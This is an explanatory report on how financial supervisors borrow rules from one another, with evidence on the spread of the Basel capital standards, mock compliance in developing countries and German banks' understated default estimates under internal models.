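# How financial supervisors copy each other and what it predicts for AI rules

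## Who financial supervisors are and how their rules spread

A financial supervisor is a public authority that oversees banks, insurers, brokers, funds or exchanges. It licenses firms, sends examiners to read their files and question their managers, and can fine them, restrict their business or close them. Supervisors in different countries have borrowed rules from one another for decades, usually without a treaty. Since 2018 they have also issued texts on artificial intelligence (AI). People disagree about whether supervisors converge on AI oversight faster than legislatures do, and whether what they converge on makes AI safer or only adds paperwork. The main evidence on both questions comes from how supervisors borrowed earlier rules.

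Countries organize financial supervision in different ways. In some, the central bank or the finance ministry does all of it. The United States splits it among the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and several other agencies. Britain put banks and securities firms under a single Financial Services Authority (FSA) in 1997, and announced in 2010 that it would abolish the FSA.

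### Law, binding rule and guidance

Suppose a legislature passes a banking act that requires every bank to manage its risks prudently. That requirement is law, and changing it takes another vote. The act also lets the supervisor write binding rules, and the supervisor requires every bank to hold capital worth at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets (a total in which riskier assets count for more). A bank that falls below 8% has broken the law, just as if the legislature had set the figure. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), in the *Introduction* to its core principles, accordingly uses the word "legislation" for both statutes and enforceable supervisory rules.

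Then the supervisor publishes a letter saying that its examiners will expect someone other than the builders of a bank's risk model to test it. This letter is guidance, a published expectation that is not itself law. A bank can ignore it without breaking a rule, but an examiner who finds that nobody has tested the model may well conclude that the bank is failing its general duty of prudence under the act. Most banks will want to avoid that dispute because the supervisor also controls their licences.

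No legislature needs to approve the letter, because the duty and the power to inspect are already in the act and the supervisor is only announcing how it means to use them. The supervisor can issue the letter within months, and the next head of the agency can withdraw it about as easily. The same freedom lets supervisors adopt foreign practices on their own. The political economist Andrew Walter observed that several central banks had moved to international supervisory standards that their governments had never formally adopted (Walter (2004), in *When Do Governments Implement Voluntary Codes and Standards?*).

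### The committees that write the common texts

Much of what supervisors borrow comes from international committees of supervisors, known as standard-setting bodies. None of them can bind anyone in law.

The central bank governors of the G-10, a group of rich economies, created the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1974. It now has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, all of them central banks or bank supervisors, according to its *Organisation and governance* page. The committee decides by consensus, and its *Charter* states that its decisions "do not have legal force". Members commit to bringing its standards into their own legal systems, through their own rule-making, by an agreed date. This commitment does not cover the committee's guidelines, which supplement the standards, or its "sound practices", which generally describe what supervisors and banks already do. The committee only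 encourages members to compare the sound practices with their own.

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) is the international body for securities supervisors. It grew out of an inter-American body in 1983. According to IOSCO's *General Information*, its ordinary members are national securities commissions, and self-regulatory organisations join as affiliates. IOSCO says its members regulate more than 95% of the world's securities markets, in some 130 jurisdictions. Its principles are also voluntary.

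The IAIS, founded in 1994, is broader still. Its members come from over 200 jurisdictions that account for 97% of the world's insurance premiums (IAIS's *What we do*), and more than half of the members are from emerging and developing economies (IAIS's *Members*). The industry federation Insurance Europe points out that the IAIS's core principles have no legal basis in the European Union, and that European policymakers decide whether and how to write them into EU rules (*International prudential developments*).

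The Financial Stability Board (FSB) sits above these three and coordinates national financial authorities and the standard-setting bodies on behalf of the G20. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from the G20 countries and a few other financial centres, along with the standard-setting bodies, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Its recommendations carry political weight but are not legally binding.

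### Four ways a rule travels

Political scientists call it diffusion when one authority's choice makes the same choice more likely elsewhere. In *Introduction*, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) sorted explanations for diffusion into four mechanisms, which most later work has kept.

Coercion is pressure from a stronger party that can change what a weaker one stands to gain or lose. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, for example, the IMF made better bank supervision a condition of its rescue loans. In a softer form of coercion, the largest financial centres settle on one approach and everyone else has to deal with a system arranged around it. Simmons and colleagues give the Basel capital accord as their example. They argue that to show coercion, a researcher has to name the party applying pressure, establish that it wanted this particular rule, and find that the adopters depended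 on that party. Gilardi (2012), in *Transnational diffusion*, would in principle exclude coercion from diffusion because an order from above differs from equals watching each other, but he keeps it in his survey because so much of the literature includes it.

Under competition, a government acts because its rivals for capital or customers have acted. For instance, a country whose banks want branches in London or New York adopts the Basel rules so that supervisors there will let its banks in. Gilardi surveyed the research and found no general race to the bottom, which is the usual fear about competition. In some fields standards rose, because producers who must already meet a strict foreign standard have reason to want the same standard at home.

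Learning happens when evidence from abroad changes a supervisor's beliefs about what a rule does. For example, a supervisor sees that foreign banks with larger cash reserves survived a panic, and raises its own requirement. In the strict version, the supervisor starts with an estimate of the rule's effect and revises it as each country's results come in, making larger revisions when the results are more consistent. Simmons and colleagues stress that governments can draw the wrong lesson from others' experience, and that they tend to look at famous successes rather than at all the cases.

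Emulation means adopting a rule because it has become the proper thing to have, whatever its measured effects. In *The diffusion of financial supervisory governance ideas*, Gandrud (2012) reports that Taiwan's Financial Supervisory Commission listed "Global Trend" among the main reasons for its creation. A former official of China's central bank told Gandrud that policymakers there had looked to Britain's FSA as the leader of "international fashion".

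The four overlap. When the IMF recommends a reform to a borrower, the finance minister may be yielding to the lender or may believe the IMF's economists. Open pressure seems not to be the main cause, at least for banking rules in poorer countries. The Global Economic Governance Programme at Oxford, drawing on 11 country case studies, concluded that global banks, the IMF and the World Bank push less directly than scholars had assumed, with some important exceptions. Local regulators, politicians and large domestic banks had their own reasons for wanting international standards, notably reputation.

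### The supervisor's own protection

One of those reasons is fear of blame. When a bank fails, politicians will ask why its supervisor did not prevent it. A supervisor who followed Basel can answer that every serious authority did the same, while one who designed a rule at home has to defend the design. Jones and Zeitz (2017), in *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards*, take this argument from the legal scholar Roberta Romano. They also give a more mundane reason, which is that writing your own regulation is daunting and costly, and the international text is ready to use. They do not test either motive, so how much blame avoidance influences supervisors is unknown.

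It is still plausible. If it is true, supervisors gain protection by adopting the text, so they are fully protected on the day they publish it, whether or not the rule works. They are also drawn towards the same design, and if that design is bad, they all find out at the same time. Britain's FSA was an international model of good practice until shortly before the British government decided to abolish it.

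### Likeness without copying

It can be hard to tell whether two countries with the same rule arrived at it independently. In 1889 the statistician Francis Galton, commenting on a comparison of marriage customs among different peoples, asked how anyone could know that the customs were independent and not "duplicate copies of the same original". Rules can also look copied when they are not. A common shock, such as a banking panic that hits ten countries in one year, can lead ten supervisors to the same remedy without any of them looking abroad. Similarly, if one consultant drafts the same text for two governments, their rules will match even though neither government's choice affected the other's. (If the consultant was carrying the first government's rule to the second, that is diffusion through a go-between.) Convergence means growing likeness of rules whatever the cause, and diffusion is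 only one process that can produce it.

Gandrud tracked who supervised banks and securities firms in 83 jurisdictions from the 1980s to 2007 and found two waves of change. In the early 1990s, many countries adopted the American model of a central bank plus a specialised securities regulator, and by 1996 just under 40% had it. From 1997, a growing number followed the British model and merged supervision into one specialised body. Names also changed. Almost no securities supervisor had a name resembling "FSA" before 1997, but about 35% did by 2007.

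The British wave came after Britain's reform, as copying would require, but that timing proves little. Gandrud found stronger evidence in banking crises, which made countries more likely to adopt the merged model only after the IMF, the Basel Committee and the British government had begun to promote it. If crises had led countries to a single supervisor just because it suits a crisis, he reasoned, they should have had the same effect before 1997. IMF loans also seemed to matter, but their effect disappeared when he added crises to the calculation. He found no convincing channel through which countries copied the American pattern, and attributed that wave to factors he could not observe.

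His evidence is suggestive but thin. The two statistical models behind the British result rest on only nine and seven reforms, and too few countries had merged their supervisors before 1997 to give a good baseline. It is also hard to tell copying from a response to shared pressures. Taiwan's commission, for example, attributed its creation both to the global trend and to mergers between financial firms in different sectors, a pressure many countries felt at the time.

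Ties between authorities give a sharper test than dates. If rules spread through some relationship, adoption should follow that relationship and not just the calendar. Researchers build this into a number, the spatial lag, which is a weighted average of what other countries had already done:

L(i, t) = Σⱼ w(i, j) · y(j, t−1)

Here y(j, t−1) is 1 if country j had the rule the year before and 0 if not, and w(i, j) is the strength of the tie between countries i and j, scaled so that each country's weights add up to 1. A country with four equally close trade rivals, three of which had the rule the year before, scores 0.75. If adoption rises with the score based on trade rivals but not with scores based on neighbours or countries that share a language, competition is the more likely explanation. In Gandrud's data, the strongest tie of this kind was regional. All six members of the Council of the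 Baltic Sea States where a central bank or ministry was still the supervisor switched to the merged model after the council began to recommend it.

Borrowed wording can also prove that one country copied another. Gilardi retells an example from the political scientist Jason Sharman, in which Venezuela copied its blacklist of foreign tax havens from Mexico's legislation. The copy kept references to the Mexican constitution, and because Mexico had listed Venezuela, Venezuela blacklisted itself. Without such mistakes, matching sentences could mean only that both countries had used the same committee's template, but these references could only have come from Mexico's text. Wording can't establish the motive, though, because a supervisor might copy the same paragraph after learning from the original or merely to protect itself from criticism.

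### Mock compliance

Copying a rule may also change nothing in practice. After the Asian crisis, the governments of rich countries promoted "best practice" standards for financial regulation. In *Governing finance*, Walter (2008) examined what happened to them in Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand. He found varying degrees of "mock" compliance, his term for formally adopting a standard without putting it into practice.

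Walter gave the reasoning in his earlier paper. Adoption can fail at four points: the legislature refuses to pass the reform, the government passes it but holds back from enforcing it, the bureaucracy lacks the skill or the will, or the firms evade it. A government under pressure from lenders and investors, whose weak domestic banks could not survive strict enforcement, has a reason to adopt the standard but enforce it leniently. Walter predicted that this would happen most where compliance is expensive for firms and hard for outsiders to check, and he judged that bank supervision clearly met both conditions.

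The official figures he collected fit the prediction. In early 2002 Indonesia's main banks reported average capital of 19.3% of risk-weighted assets, well above the 12.4% reported by American banks. A year later the rating agency Moody's graded the financial strength of Indonesian banks at E, the bottom of its scale, and that of American banks at B. Capital and financial strength are different things, but Indonesia was not the only country with high reported capital and a low grade. Japan, South Korea and Thailand all reported ratios above 10% and all received a D-minus. Carney (2011), in *Financial Regulatory Harmonization in East Asia*, studied corporate governance rules and reached a similar view, that actors in the region generally "feign compliance".

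A supervisor with a dozen examiners can sincerely adopt a rule that would need a hundred to enforce. Simmons and colleagues cite research on international labour treaties that many poor countries signed without the money to carry them out. Welfare spending rose afterwards only in rich countries.

### Measuring speed and substance

To compare cases as different as capital rules and AI guidance, this report measures speed as the time from the first text until half of a stated group has adopted. Halfway is a sensible mark because adoption tends to follow an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off. The halfway point usually falls in the fast stretch, and a few holdouts cannot distort it. The group has to be stated because the same rule can spread quickly among Basel Committee members and slowly among all countries. The time should be measured separately to the published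 text, to the rule taking effect (for guidance, the date from which examiners apply it) and to the first enforcement against a firm, because mock compliance occurs in the gaps between these dates.

The substance of a rule needs a separate test with four questions. Does the rule have a measurable outcome? Does someone other than the firm check it? Does failing have a consequence? Does the rule apply to whoever controls the risk? A rule that fails on all four is unlikely to prevent harm, though passing all four doesn't prove that it will.

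An invented example illustrates both. The group is ten bank supervisors, A to J. Supervisor A publishes the first text, on how quickly banks must restore card payments after a computer failure. An observer follows all ten supervisors for 72 months.

| Step | Months after A's text at which supervisors took it | Half the group (5 of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Text published | 0, 5, 9, 14, 20, 26, 31, 45 | 20 months |
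| Rule in force | 12, 18, 24, 30, 38, 50 | 38 months |
| First enforcement | 40, 55 | not reached by month 72 |

Under the first interpretation, this is fast. The next comparison is between A's text and the one that E, the fifth to publish, issued in month 20.

| Question | A's text | E's text |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable outcome? | Yes: payments back within 4 hours | No: "timely" recovery |
| Outside check? | Yes: a yearly test by an independent firm | No: the bank certifies itself |
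| Consequence? | Yes: a fine for each failed test | No |
| Reach over whoever controls the risk? | No | No |

A scores three out of four and E scores zero, yet E still counts as an adopter, and its text brought the group to the halfway mark. Both fail on reach because seven in ten banks in each country run their payments on computers rented from one cloud company, which neither supervisor may inspect. A can fine a bank when the cloud company's computers fail, but the company has no licence that A could threaten to withdraw.

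## The Basel capital rules outside the committee that wrote them

The Basel capital rules have been spreading for almost four decades, and researchers have counted who adopted each component. A capital requirement sets how much of a bank's funding must come from its owners rather than from depositors and other lenders. Losses come out of the owners' money first. Suppose a bank lends businesses $1,000 million, with $80 million coming from its shareholders and $920 million from depositors. If borrowers fail to repay $50 million, the shareholders bear the whole loss. If they fail to repay $100 million, the shareholders' money runs out and the depositors are $20 million short.

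Basel I (1988) set minimum capital at 8% of risk-weighted assets. At least half had to be Tier 1 capital, the kind that absorbs losses best. Basel II (2004) kept the 8% but replaced the simple risk weights with a choice of methods, the most advanced of which let banks use their own models. It also added a charge for operational risk (losses from fraud, error or failed systems) and two "pillars" covering supervisors' reviews of each bank and public disclosure. Basel III, which the committee agreed in stages between 2010 and 2017, responded to the 2008 financial crisis. It raised the Tier 1 minimum from 4% to 6%, added a 2.5% buffer on top, and required banks to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress. It also set a leverage ratio, which requires capital of at least 3% of assets, without risk weights. Jones and Zeitz put the lengths of the three texts at 30 pages, more than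 300 and more than 600.

### From a dozen countries to more than a hundred

The committee wrote Basel I for internationally active banks in its member countries. *Financial convergence in the financial periphery* (Jones and Zeitz, 2019) reports that by the late 1990s more than 100 countries outside the committee had based their banking rules on it. The IMF and the World Bank encouraged every country to adopt it, and it was simple enough for most supervisors to apply.

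Nobody campaigned like that for Basel II or III. In 2011 the World Bank, the IMF and the FSB advised countries with few international banks or few skilled supervisors to get the basics right first and adopt the advanced standards at their own pace. Jones (2020), in *Regulatory interdependence in global finance*, concludes that poorer countries have gone further in adopting the standards than this advice seems to warrant.

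The usual evidence is a 2015 survey by the Financial Stability Institute, a body at the Bank for International Settlements that works with supervisors worldwide. VoxEU's *Basel standards and developing countries* (2018) reports that 90 of 100 jurisdictions outside the committee had taken steps towards Basel II, with 71 having at least one component in place and 19 still drafting. For Basel III the total was 81, with 41 having at least one component in place and 40 still drafting.

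These numbers are less reliable than they look. The survey report itself, the Financial Stability Institute's *Basel II, 2.5 and III Implementation* (2015), counts 98 jurisdictions. It prints their answers unedited and carries over 25 of them from the year before. Colombia reported that the standardised Basel II method for credit risk had been in force since 2005, but noted beside that entry that its capital charges for credit risk still followed Basel I. Bolivia reported final rules for all ten components of Basel II, relying largely on a 2013 law that allowed for every method, although some of the detailed regulations were still unwritten.

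A later survey of 100 non-members used a different question and found much more modest adoption. Jones reports that in 2018, 60 of them had national regulations based on Basel I, 10 on Basel II and 30 on Basel III. The two results can both be correct, since a country that keeps Basel I for its capital calculation and borrows the Basel II disclosure rules would count as an adopter in the first survey and as a Basel I country in the second.

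### Measuring the ties

Jones and Zeitz wanted to know which connections between countries spread the rules. In 2008, Colombia and Madagascar each had six foreign-owned banks. Colombia's came from Germany, Spain, Britain and the United States, which were all well advanced in adopting Basel. Madagascar's came from France, Mauritius and Mali, and Mauritius and Mali had adopted much less. Jones and Zeitz counted six of the ten Basel II components in Colombia and one in Madagascar. They suspected that the difference depended more on which countries each was connected to than on how many connections it had.

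To test this they used a spatial lag model. It explains adoption in one country by the weighted adoption of the countries it is tied to:

y(i, t) = a + ρ · L(i, t−1) + b · x(i, t−1) + e(i, t)

Here y(i, t) is the number of Basel II components that country i has adopted by year t, from 0 to 10. L(i, t−1) is the previous year's spatial lag, now calculated from the number of components adopted instead of a yes or no. x is the country's own features, such as the size of its financial sector, a is a constant, and e is the part the model doesn't explain. The researchers want to estimate ρ (rho), which is how many more components a country has when the countries it is tied to averaged one more the year before.

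This example uses three countries and invented numbers. B sits on the Basel Committee, so the model takes its adoption as given. A and C are outsiders. A's banks operate in both B and C, while C's banks operate only in B. Last year C had 2 components. The example sets a to 1 and ρ to 0.5, and leaves out x and e.

| Invented figures | Country A (tied to B and C) | Country C (tied to B only) |
|---|---|---|
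| Spatial lag if B has 8 components | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5 | 8 |
| Predicted adoption | 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 | 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 |
| Spatial lag if B has 10 components | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 | 10 |
| Predicted adoption | 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 | 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 |

If B has two more components, the prediction rises by one component for C and by half a component for A, because A's prediction depends on C as well as B.

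The dataset covers 96 jurisdictions outside the committee in 2008 and 65 in 2013, after the rest of the G20 had joined the committee. It treats one country as tied to another in four ways: if it hosts a bank from the other country, if one of its own banks operates there, if the two countries' supervisors belong to at least one of the same 12 international networks, or if the two have the same sovereign credit rating and so compete for the same investors. As a check, the researchers added a fifth measure for trading partners. If trade had predicted adoption of the Basel rules as well as the other ties did, the banking ties would have been a proxy for general openness.

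In the 2008 data two ties stood out. When the countries where a jurisdiction's banks operated averaged one more component, the jurisdiction itself had 0.57 more. When its fellow members in supervisors' networks averaged one more, it had 1.09 more. Trade made no detectable difference. Neither did competition for capital, and foreign banks at home mattered only until the other ties entered the calculation. (That is awkward for the Colombia and Madagascar comparison, which is about exactly this tie.)

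Domestic conditions, including whether a country had the kind of banks the rules were written for, mattered about as much as its supervisor's connections. A difference of one standard deviation in lending to the private sector was associated with a difference of 0.6 of a component, and the same difference in how far a few large banks dominated banking was associated with almost one. The equivalent figures for the two significant ties were about 0.7 and 0.9.

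By 2013 the pattern had changed, and competition for capital was the only tie that clearly predicted adoption. A country whose rivals had adopted three more components tended to have adopted 0.83 more itself. Jones and Zeitz attribute the change to Brazil, China and South Korea, which had banks abroad, joining the committee, while the smaller economies that remained outside cared more about attracting investors. They may be right, but with 65 countries and five overlapping scores, an effect can also disappear because the data cannot separate it from the others. In further tests with a different estimation method, the effect of supervisors' networks remained but the effect of banks abroad did not.

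The estimate of 1.09 is hard to take literally. If every supervisor responded to its peers by more than they had moved, one country's small step would lead to larger and larger responses until the whole network had adopted everything. Some of the estimate probably reflects influences that network members share, such as the same consultants or the same regional crisis, which the controls for region only partly remove. Causation may also run the other way, because banks may prefer to expand into countries whose rules already resemble their own.

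The study's design cannot show how fast a rule spreads along a tie, because it compares countries at two moments and the researchers say their theory predicts nothing about timing. It also cannot separate learning from emulation, since both would produce the same number. It counts formal adoption but does not measure what examiners or banks did afterward.

### Fear of closed markets in East Asia

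Case studies can provide more evidence about motives. The political scientist Hyoung-kyu Chey traced Taiwan and South Korea's adoption of Basel I to supervisors' worry that foreign markets might shut out banks that failed to comply. Jones and Zeitz, drawing on his work, explain that the US Federal Reserve may license a foreign bank only if its home authorities supervise the whole group comprehensively, and that European countries may restrict banks from places with weaker regimes. Neither law made Basel a formal condition, but in practice American and European officials used it as their reference point when judging foreign supervisors.

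This looks like competition for market access, with an element of soft coercion from whoever controls the market. It also fits the statistical result for banks abroad. Taiwan remained eager to adopt the rules. Although it is not a member of the committee, it reported that all ten components of Basel II were in force in 2007, the year by which the committee expected its members to finish.

A country that adopts a rule to satisfy foreigners has little reason to enforce it once they are satisfied. Chey described Japan's implementation of Basel I between 1998 and 2003 as "cosmetic compliance", even though Japan had helped to write the accord. In *Ethiopia's Banking Sector Transition to Basel II and III*, a commentary for allAfrica, the lawyer Hassen Mama Muse writes that Japanese supervisors let essentially insolvent banks report capital ratios that met the international standard. Moody's gave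 Japanese banks low grades, which suggests that at least some outsiders did not believe those ratios.

### Eleven developing countries

The Oxford project examined ten countries and the West African Economic and Monetary Union, whose eight members share a central bank and banking rules. The researchers interviewed more than 200 supervisors, bankers and experts. In 2015 only Pakistan, Kenya and Nigeria had adopted any component of Basel II or III, but by January 2019 all except Ethiopia had adopted at least one. The table, based on Jones, shows how many of the 18 components each adopted.

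| Route | Who drove it | Jurisdictions and components |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Politicians wanting a larger role in global finance | Pakistan 14, Rwanda 10, Ghana 8 |
| Adoption | The IMF, working with the regional central bank | West African union 10 |
| Selective adoption | Supervisors in close touch with foreign peers | Tanzania 8, Kenya 7, Bolivia 5 |
| Mock compliance | Supervisors who feared exposing weak banks | Nigeria 6 |
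| Mock compliance | Politicians who wanted to keep control of lending | Angola 5, Vietnam 3 |
| Refusal | A government directing credit to industry | Ethiopia 0 |

Ghana shows how much Basel adoption can depend on which party is in office. The New Patriotic Party wanted to make the country a financial centre for West Africa, and Basel work advanced when it governed. The rival National Democratic Congress preferred to steer credit to productive industries and support local banks. In 2015 Ghana had taken no steps on Basel II. The New Patriotic Party began a sweeping banking reform in 2017, and within about two years the country had eight components in place.

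In Nigeria, the supervisors believed in the new rules, and the large banks wanted them to show that they were sound as they expanded abroad. But several smaller banks were fragile. Strict enforcement would have forced the supervisors to intervene in those banks, despite resistance from politicians and the risk that people would lose confidence in the whole sector. So the supervisors adopted the rules but were slow to enforce them.

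*Angola*, by Soares de Oliveira and Engebretsen, describes a different problem, in which banks often lent to insiders without collateral and so helped the regime keep its political support. After a payments crisis in 2009 and the fall in oil prices from 2014, the country issued a burst of new regulation to keep its banks connected to the outside world, but the lending did not change. On paper, a capital ratio passes the substance test well, since a supervisor can check it and punish violations, and it applies to the bank that takes the risk. Angola had the ratio, but nobody was willing to enforce it against a well-connected bank.

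The Global Economic Governance Programme's *Pathways to convergence and divergence* also describes a route led by large domestic banks. None of the eleven countries took it, although Pakistan's banks pushed for Basel III once they had expanded abroad. Banks in these countries are usually too small a part of the economy to dictate the rules.

Weis, in *Ethiopia*, explains that Ethiopia refused the Basel rules because its government was imitating the East Asian economies that had industrialised with state-directed credit. The government kept foreign banks out, and Ethiopian banks had no plans to expand abroad, so neither had much reason to adopt the rules as a signal to foreigners. Weis expected pressure for change as the banks ran short of capital.

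In November 2025, as Ethiopia was opening its banking sector to foreign investment, the National Bank of Ethiopia issued a directive that combines parts of Basel II and III and raises the minimum capital ratio from 8% to 11%, as Addis Fortune's *NBE Updates Banking Supervision with Basel-Aligned Capital Rules* (2025) reported. Banks had to start reporting on the new basis from the quarter ending 31 March 2026 and must comply in full by 31 December 2026. Ethiopia held out against the rules while its banking sector was closed and adopted them as the sector opened, which is what the Oxford account would predict, though one case is weak evidence.

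### Why adopt a rule that fits badly?

Critics have a strong case that Basel II and III suit poor countries badly. The committee designed the rules for large banks that trade complex products across borders. Banks in small economies are more likely to fail because of an external shock, such as a fall in export prices, or because they have set aside too little for bad loans, and the newer rules do little about either risk. The rules also take up skilled staff's time. In an FSB survey, supervisors in emerging and developing countries named a shortage of such staff as the main obstacle to implementing the standards.

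The Basel rules often don't require banks to hold more capital than they already did. More than a third of African supervisors already required more than Basel II or III does, according to research that Jones and Zeitz cite. In a 2011 World Bank survey of supervisors outside the committee, only 15% said that Basel II had significantly affected how much capital their banks held. For most of the others, the new standard seems to have changed the calculations and paperwork far more than the amount of capital. I don't expect that to be true of every component, and the survey predates most of Basel III.

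In the commentary on Ethiopia, Muse also complains that the standard method for credit risk relies on ratings from agencies such as Moody's, which very few Ethiopian companies have. Banks would have to give loans to companies without ratings a risk weight of 100% or even 150%, and might buy government bonds instead of lending to business. A 150% weight would be a real penalty, but at 100% a business loan needs the same capital as it did under Basel I. Jones and Zeitz argue instead that a country without ratings gains little by leaving Basel I.

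Supervisors and politicians in these countries mostly gave reasons that had little to do with fit. Iran's central bank governor promised to move quickly on the latest standards in January 2016, three days after the end of economic sanctions, because he wanted foreign banks to deal with Iranian ones again. Vietnamese supervisors wanted a "common language" with the home authorities of the foreign banks they were letting in. An executive director of the Reserve Bank of India warned in 2015 that a reputation for weaker rules "will put Indian banks at a disadvantage in global competition". (India had joined the committee by then and had a commitment to keep as well.)

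The IMF's influence was uneven. Belize told the 2015 survey that it was not implementing Basel II or III because the IMF had said in 2011 that a country with only traditional banking did not need them. In francophone West Africa, where banking is also simple, the IMF strongly encouraged adoption.

These reasons explain why the critics' advice has had so little effect, though they don't show that the critics are wrong. Foreign investors and supervisors can't easily inspect a bank in Kigali or Luanda, so they check whether the country has adopted a familiar standard. Jones found that countries seem to get much the same benefit in outsiders' eyes from adopting the standards partly as from adopting them in full. If so, it makes sense for them to adopt the parts that are easy or useful and change the rest. The Philippines adjusted the risk weights on loans to small and medium-sized firms so that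 banks would keep lending to them, and Kenya wrote simpler liquidity rules than the ones in Basel III. But a supervisor could also get the benefit by adopting a few components and enforcing none of them.

### Members are late too

Committee members roughly kept to the agreed dates for the core of Basel III. By August 2016 all of them were enforcing its risk-based capital rules and the 30-day liquidity requirement, according to A&O Shearman's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision Progress Report on Basel III Implementation* (2016).

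Adoption of the last part of Basel III has gone worse. The committee finished it in December 2017 and, during the pandemic, postponed the starting date by a year to 1 January 2023. The EU began to apply most of it in January 2025 but put off the rules on trading risks until 2027. Britain chose to start in January 2027. The American agencies published a proposal only in July 2023. Large banks fiercely opposed it, and the agencies did not adopt it in that form. Rich members had departed from Basel texts before. The EU and the United States now put less trust in Basel as a mark of good supervision, because each doubts the other's version of Basel III.

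Delay can spread between countries, because a supervisor whose peers are waiting has a good excuse to wait. In *Why do countries implement Basel II?*, Cho (2013) compiled data on 150 countries and studied Chile, Hong Kong, South Korea and Malaysia in depth. He found that countries' decisions depended heavily on those of closely connected countries, and that this dependence reinforced partial, gradual and late implementation as well as convergence.

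Legislatures also cause delays. Chile said in the 2015 survey that Basel II required an amendment to its banking act, and that it could not say when Congress would approve one. Egypt's central bank, by contrast, published a discussion paper in 2010 and had its main capital rules in force in 2012.

### How fast, and without which parts

More than 100 countries outside the Basel Committee, over half of the world's countries, adopted Basel I in about ten years. Within 11 years of Basel II, more than half of the 100 non-members surveyed had adopted at least one of its ten components. By the stricter measure of how many components each country adopted, Basel II never reached the halfway mark. In 2015 the average non-member had adopted 3.5 components, and 29 had adopted none. About five years after the first Basel III text, 41 of the 100 had adopted at least part of it, with an average of 1.3 components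 out of eight. Committee members, which had a deadline and were monitored by the committee, took about six years to bring the core of Basel III into force in all their jurisdictions. No comparable figures exist for when countries first enforced the rules against a bank.

The parts that countries took from Basel III by 2015 were as follows, in the count by Jones and Zeitz.

| Basel III component | Non-members with it, out of 100 |
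|---|---|
| Stricter definition of capital | 34 |
| 2.5% capital buffer | 24 |
| 30-day liquidity requirement | 21 |
| Extra buffer for credit booms | 16 |
| Extra rules for banks important to the domestic economy | 15 |
| Leverage ratio | 13 |
| Capital for risks in derivatives and similar deals | 10 |
| Extra capital for globally important banks | 1 |

Some of the gaps are harmless. Hardly any country outside the committee is home to a globally important bank, and few have much of a derivatives market. Costa Rica left out the Basel II rules on securitisation (bundling loans for sale to investors) because its banks rarely did any.

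Complexity is the usual explanation for the other gaps, but it only partly explains them. The leverage ratio is about the simplest rule in the package and the hardest for a bank to manipulate, yet fewer countries had adopted it than the liquidity requirement, which needs far more data. The leverage ratio was one of the newer components, dating from 2013, so some supervisors may not have reached it yet.

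The explanation fits Basel II much better. Most non-members chose the simple methods, in which the supervisor or a rating agency supplies the key figures. Only 19 of the 100 let banks calculate any of their required capital with internal models, and that number had not grown since 2010.

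## Banks' own risk models under Basel

Countries that did allow internal models accepted Basel II's most ambitious idea, that a bank may calculate its own capital requirement if its supervisor is satisfied with how it builds, documents, tests and governs the model. Supervisors now ask for much the same things when a bank uses AI, which makes internal models the closest precedent for AI oversight in finance. Banks have also used internal models long enough for researchers to compare the models' predictions with what happened.

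### From a default estimate to a capital requirement

The main output of a lending model is the probability of default, the chance that a borrower will fail to pay within the next year. For a company, the bank usually estimates it from the company's accounts, with some allowance for softer information such as the quality of its managers. The bank then puts the estimate into a formula that the Basel Committee wrote and banks cannot change. The other inputs are the share of the loan the bank would lose in a default, the amount outstanding at that point and the length of the loan. Supervisors fix most of these inputs in the "foundation" version of the method, while the bank estimates them too in the "advanced" version.

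The committee designed the formula to cover losses in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand should be worse. Under the formula, about 3.4% of companies with an estimated default risk of 0.10% would default in that year, as would about 14% of companies with an estimated risk of 1.00%. The formula multiplies that share by the loss on each default (here 40% of the loan), subtracts the losses expected in an ordinary year, and adds an allowance for the loan's length. The result, rescaled, is the risk weight. The weights below come from *Illustrative Risk Weights Calculated Under the Internal Ratings-Based (IRB) Approach* (2022), a page in the rulebook of the Saudi central bank (SAMA), and assume a loan of two and a half years.

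| €10 million loan to a company | Estimated default risk 0.10% | Estimated default risk 1.00% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk weight | 26.36% | 82.06% |
| Risk-weighted assets | €2,636,000 | €8,206,000 |
| Capital at 8% | €210,880 | €656,480 |

With a standard risk weight of 100%, the same loan would need €800,000 of capital. If the two columns are two banks' estimates for the same company, the more optimistic bank needs €445,600 less capital than the other, enough to support another €21 million of loans at its lower risk weight.

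The formula is steepest for the safest borrowers. Raising a borrower's estimated probability of default from 0.05% to 0.10% adds almost nine percentage points to the risk weight, about as much as raising it from 5% to 6%. A bank that wants to hold less capital therefore gains most by lowering estimates that are already tiny. Those estimates are also the hardest to disprove, because so few of the borrowers default in any year.

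### What German banks predicted

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes the strict process, begun in 2007, by which German supervisors approved banks' own risk models. A bank submitted a plan listing its loan portfolios and the dates, up to five years ahead, on which each would move to the model-based method. For each portfolio, it had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years and that the model suited the purpose. Supervisors examined the models in turn and held back those with too little data. After approval, the bank had to validate the model every year and adjust it if the estimates didn't match actual defaults. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the study applied, mostly the largest.

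This slow rollout let the researchers compare loans within the same bank. For several years, a bank's default estimates determined its capital for some loans, while others were still on the standard method. The bank reported estimates for both, and the researchers checked them against Germany's central register of loans of €1.5 million or more.

| Average for the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Loans where the estimate determined capital | Loans still on the standard method |
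|---|---|---|
| Default rate the banks predicted | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate charged | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks predicted too few defaults on loans where a low estimate reduced the capital they had to hold, and slightly too many on loans where it did not. The two groups of loans had different borrowers, so the researchers also looked at companies that had one loan of each kind, from two different banks. Both banks should estimate roughly the same default risk for the same company, since a default on one loan generally counts as a default on all of them. The estimates that affected capital were still 22 to 29% lower than those that did not.

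If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%. About 70% of that increase came from the quarter of loans that the banks rated safest. The banks had predicted that 0.06% of those loans would default in a year, but 0.53% did.

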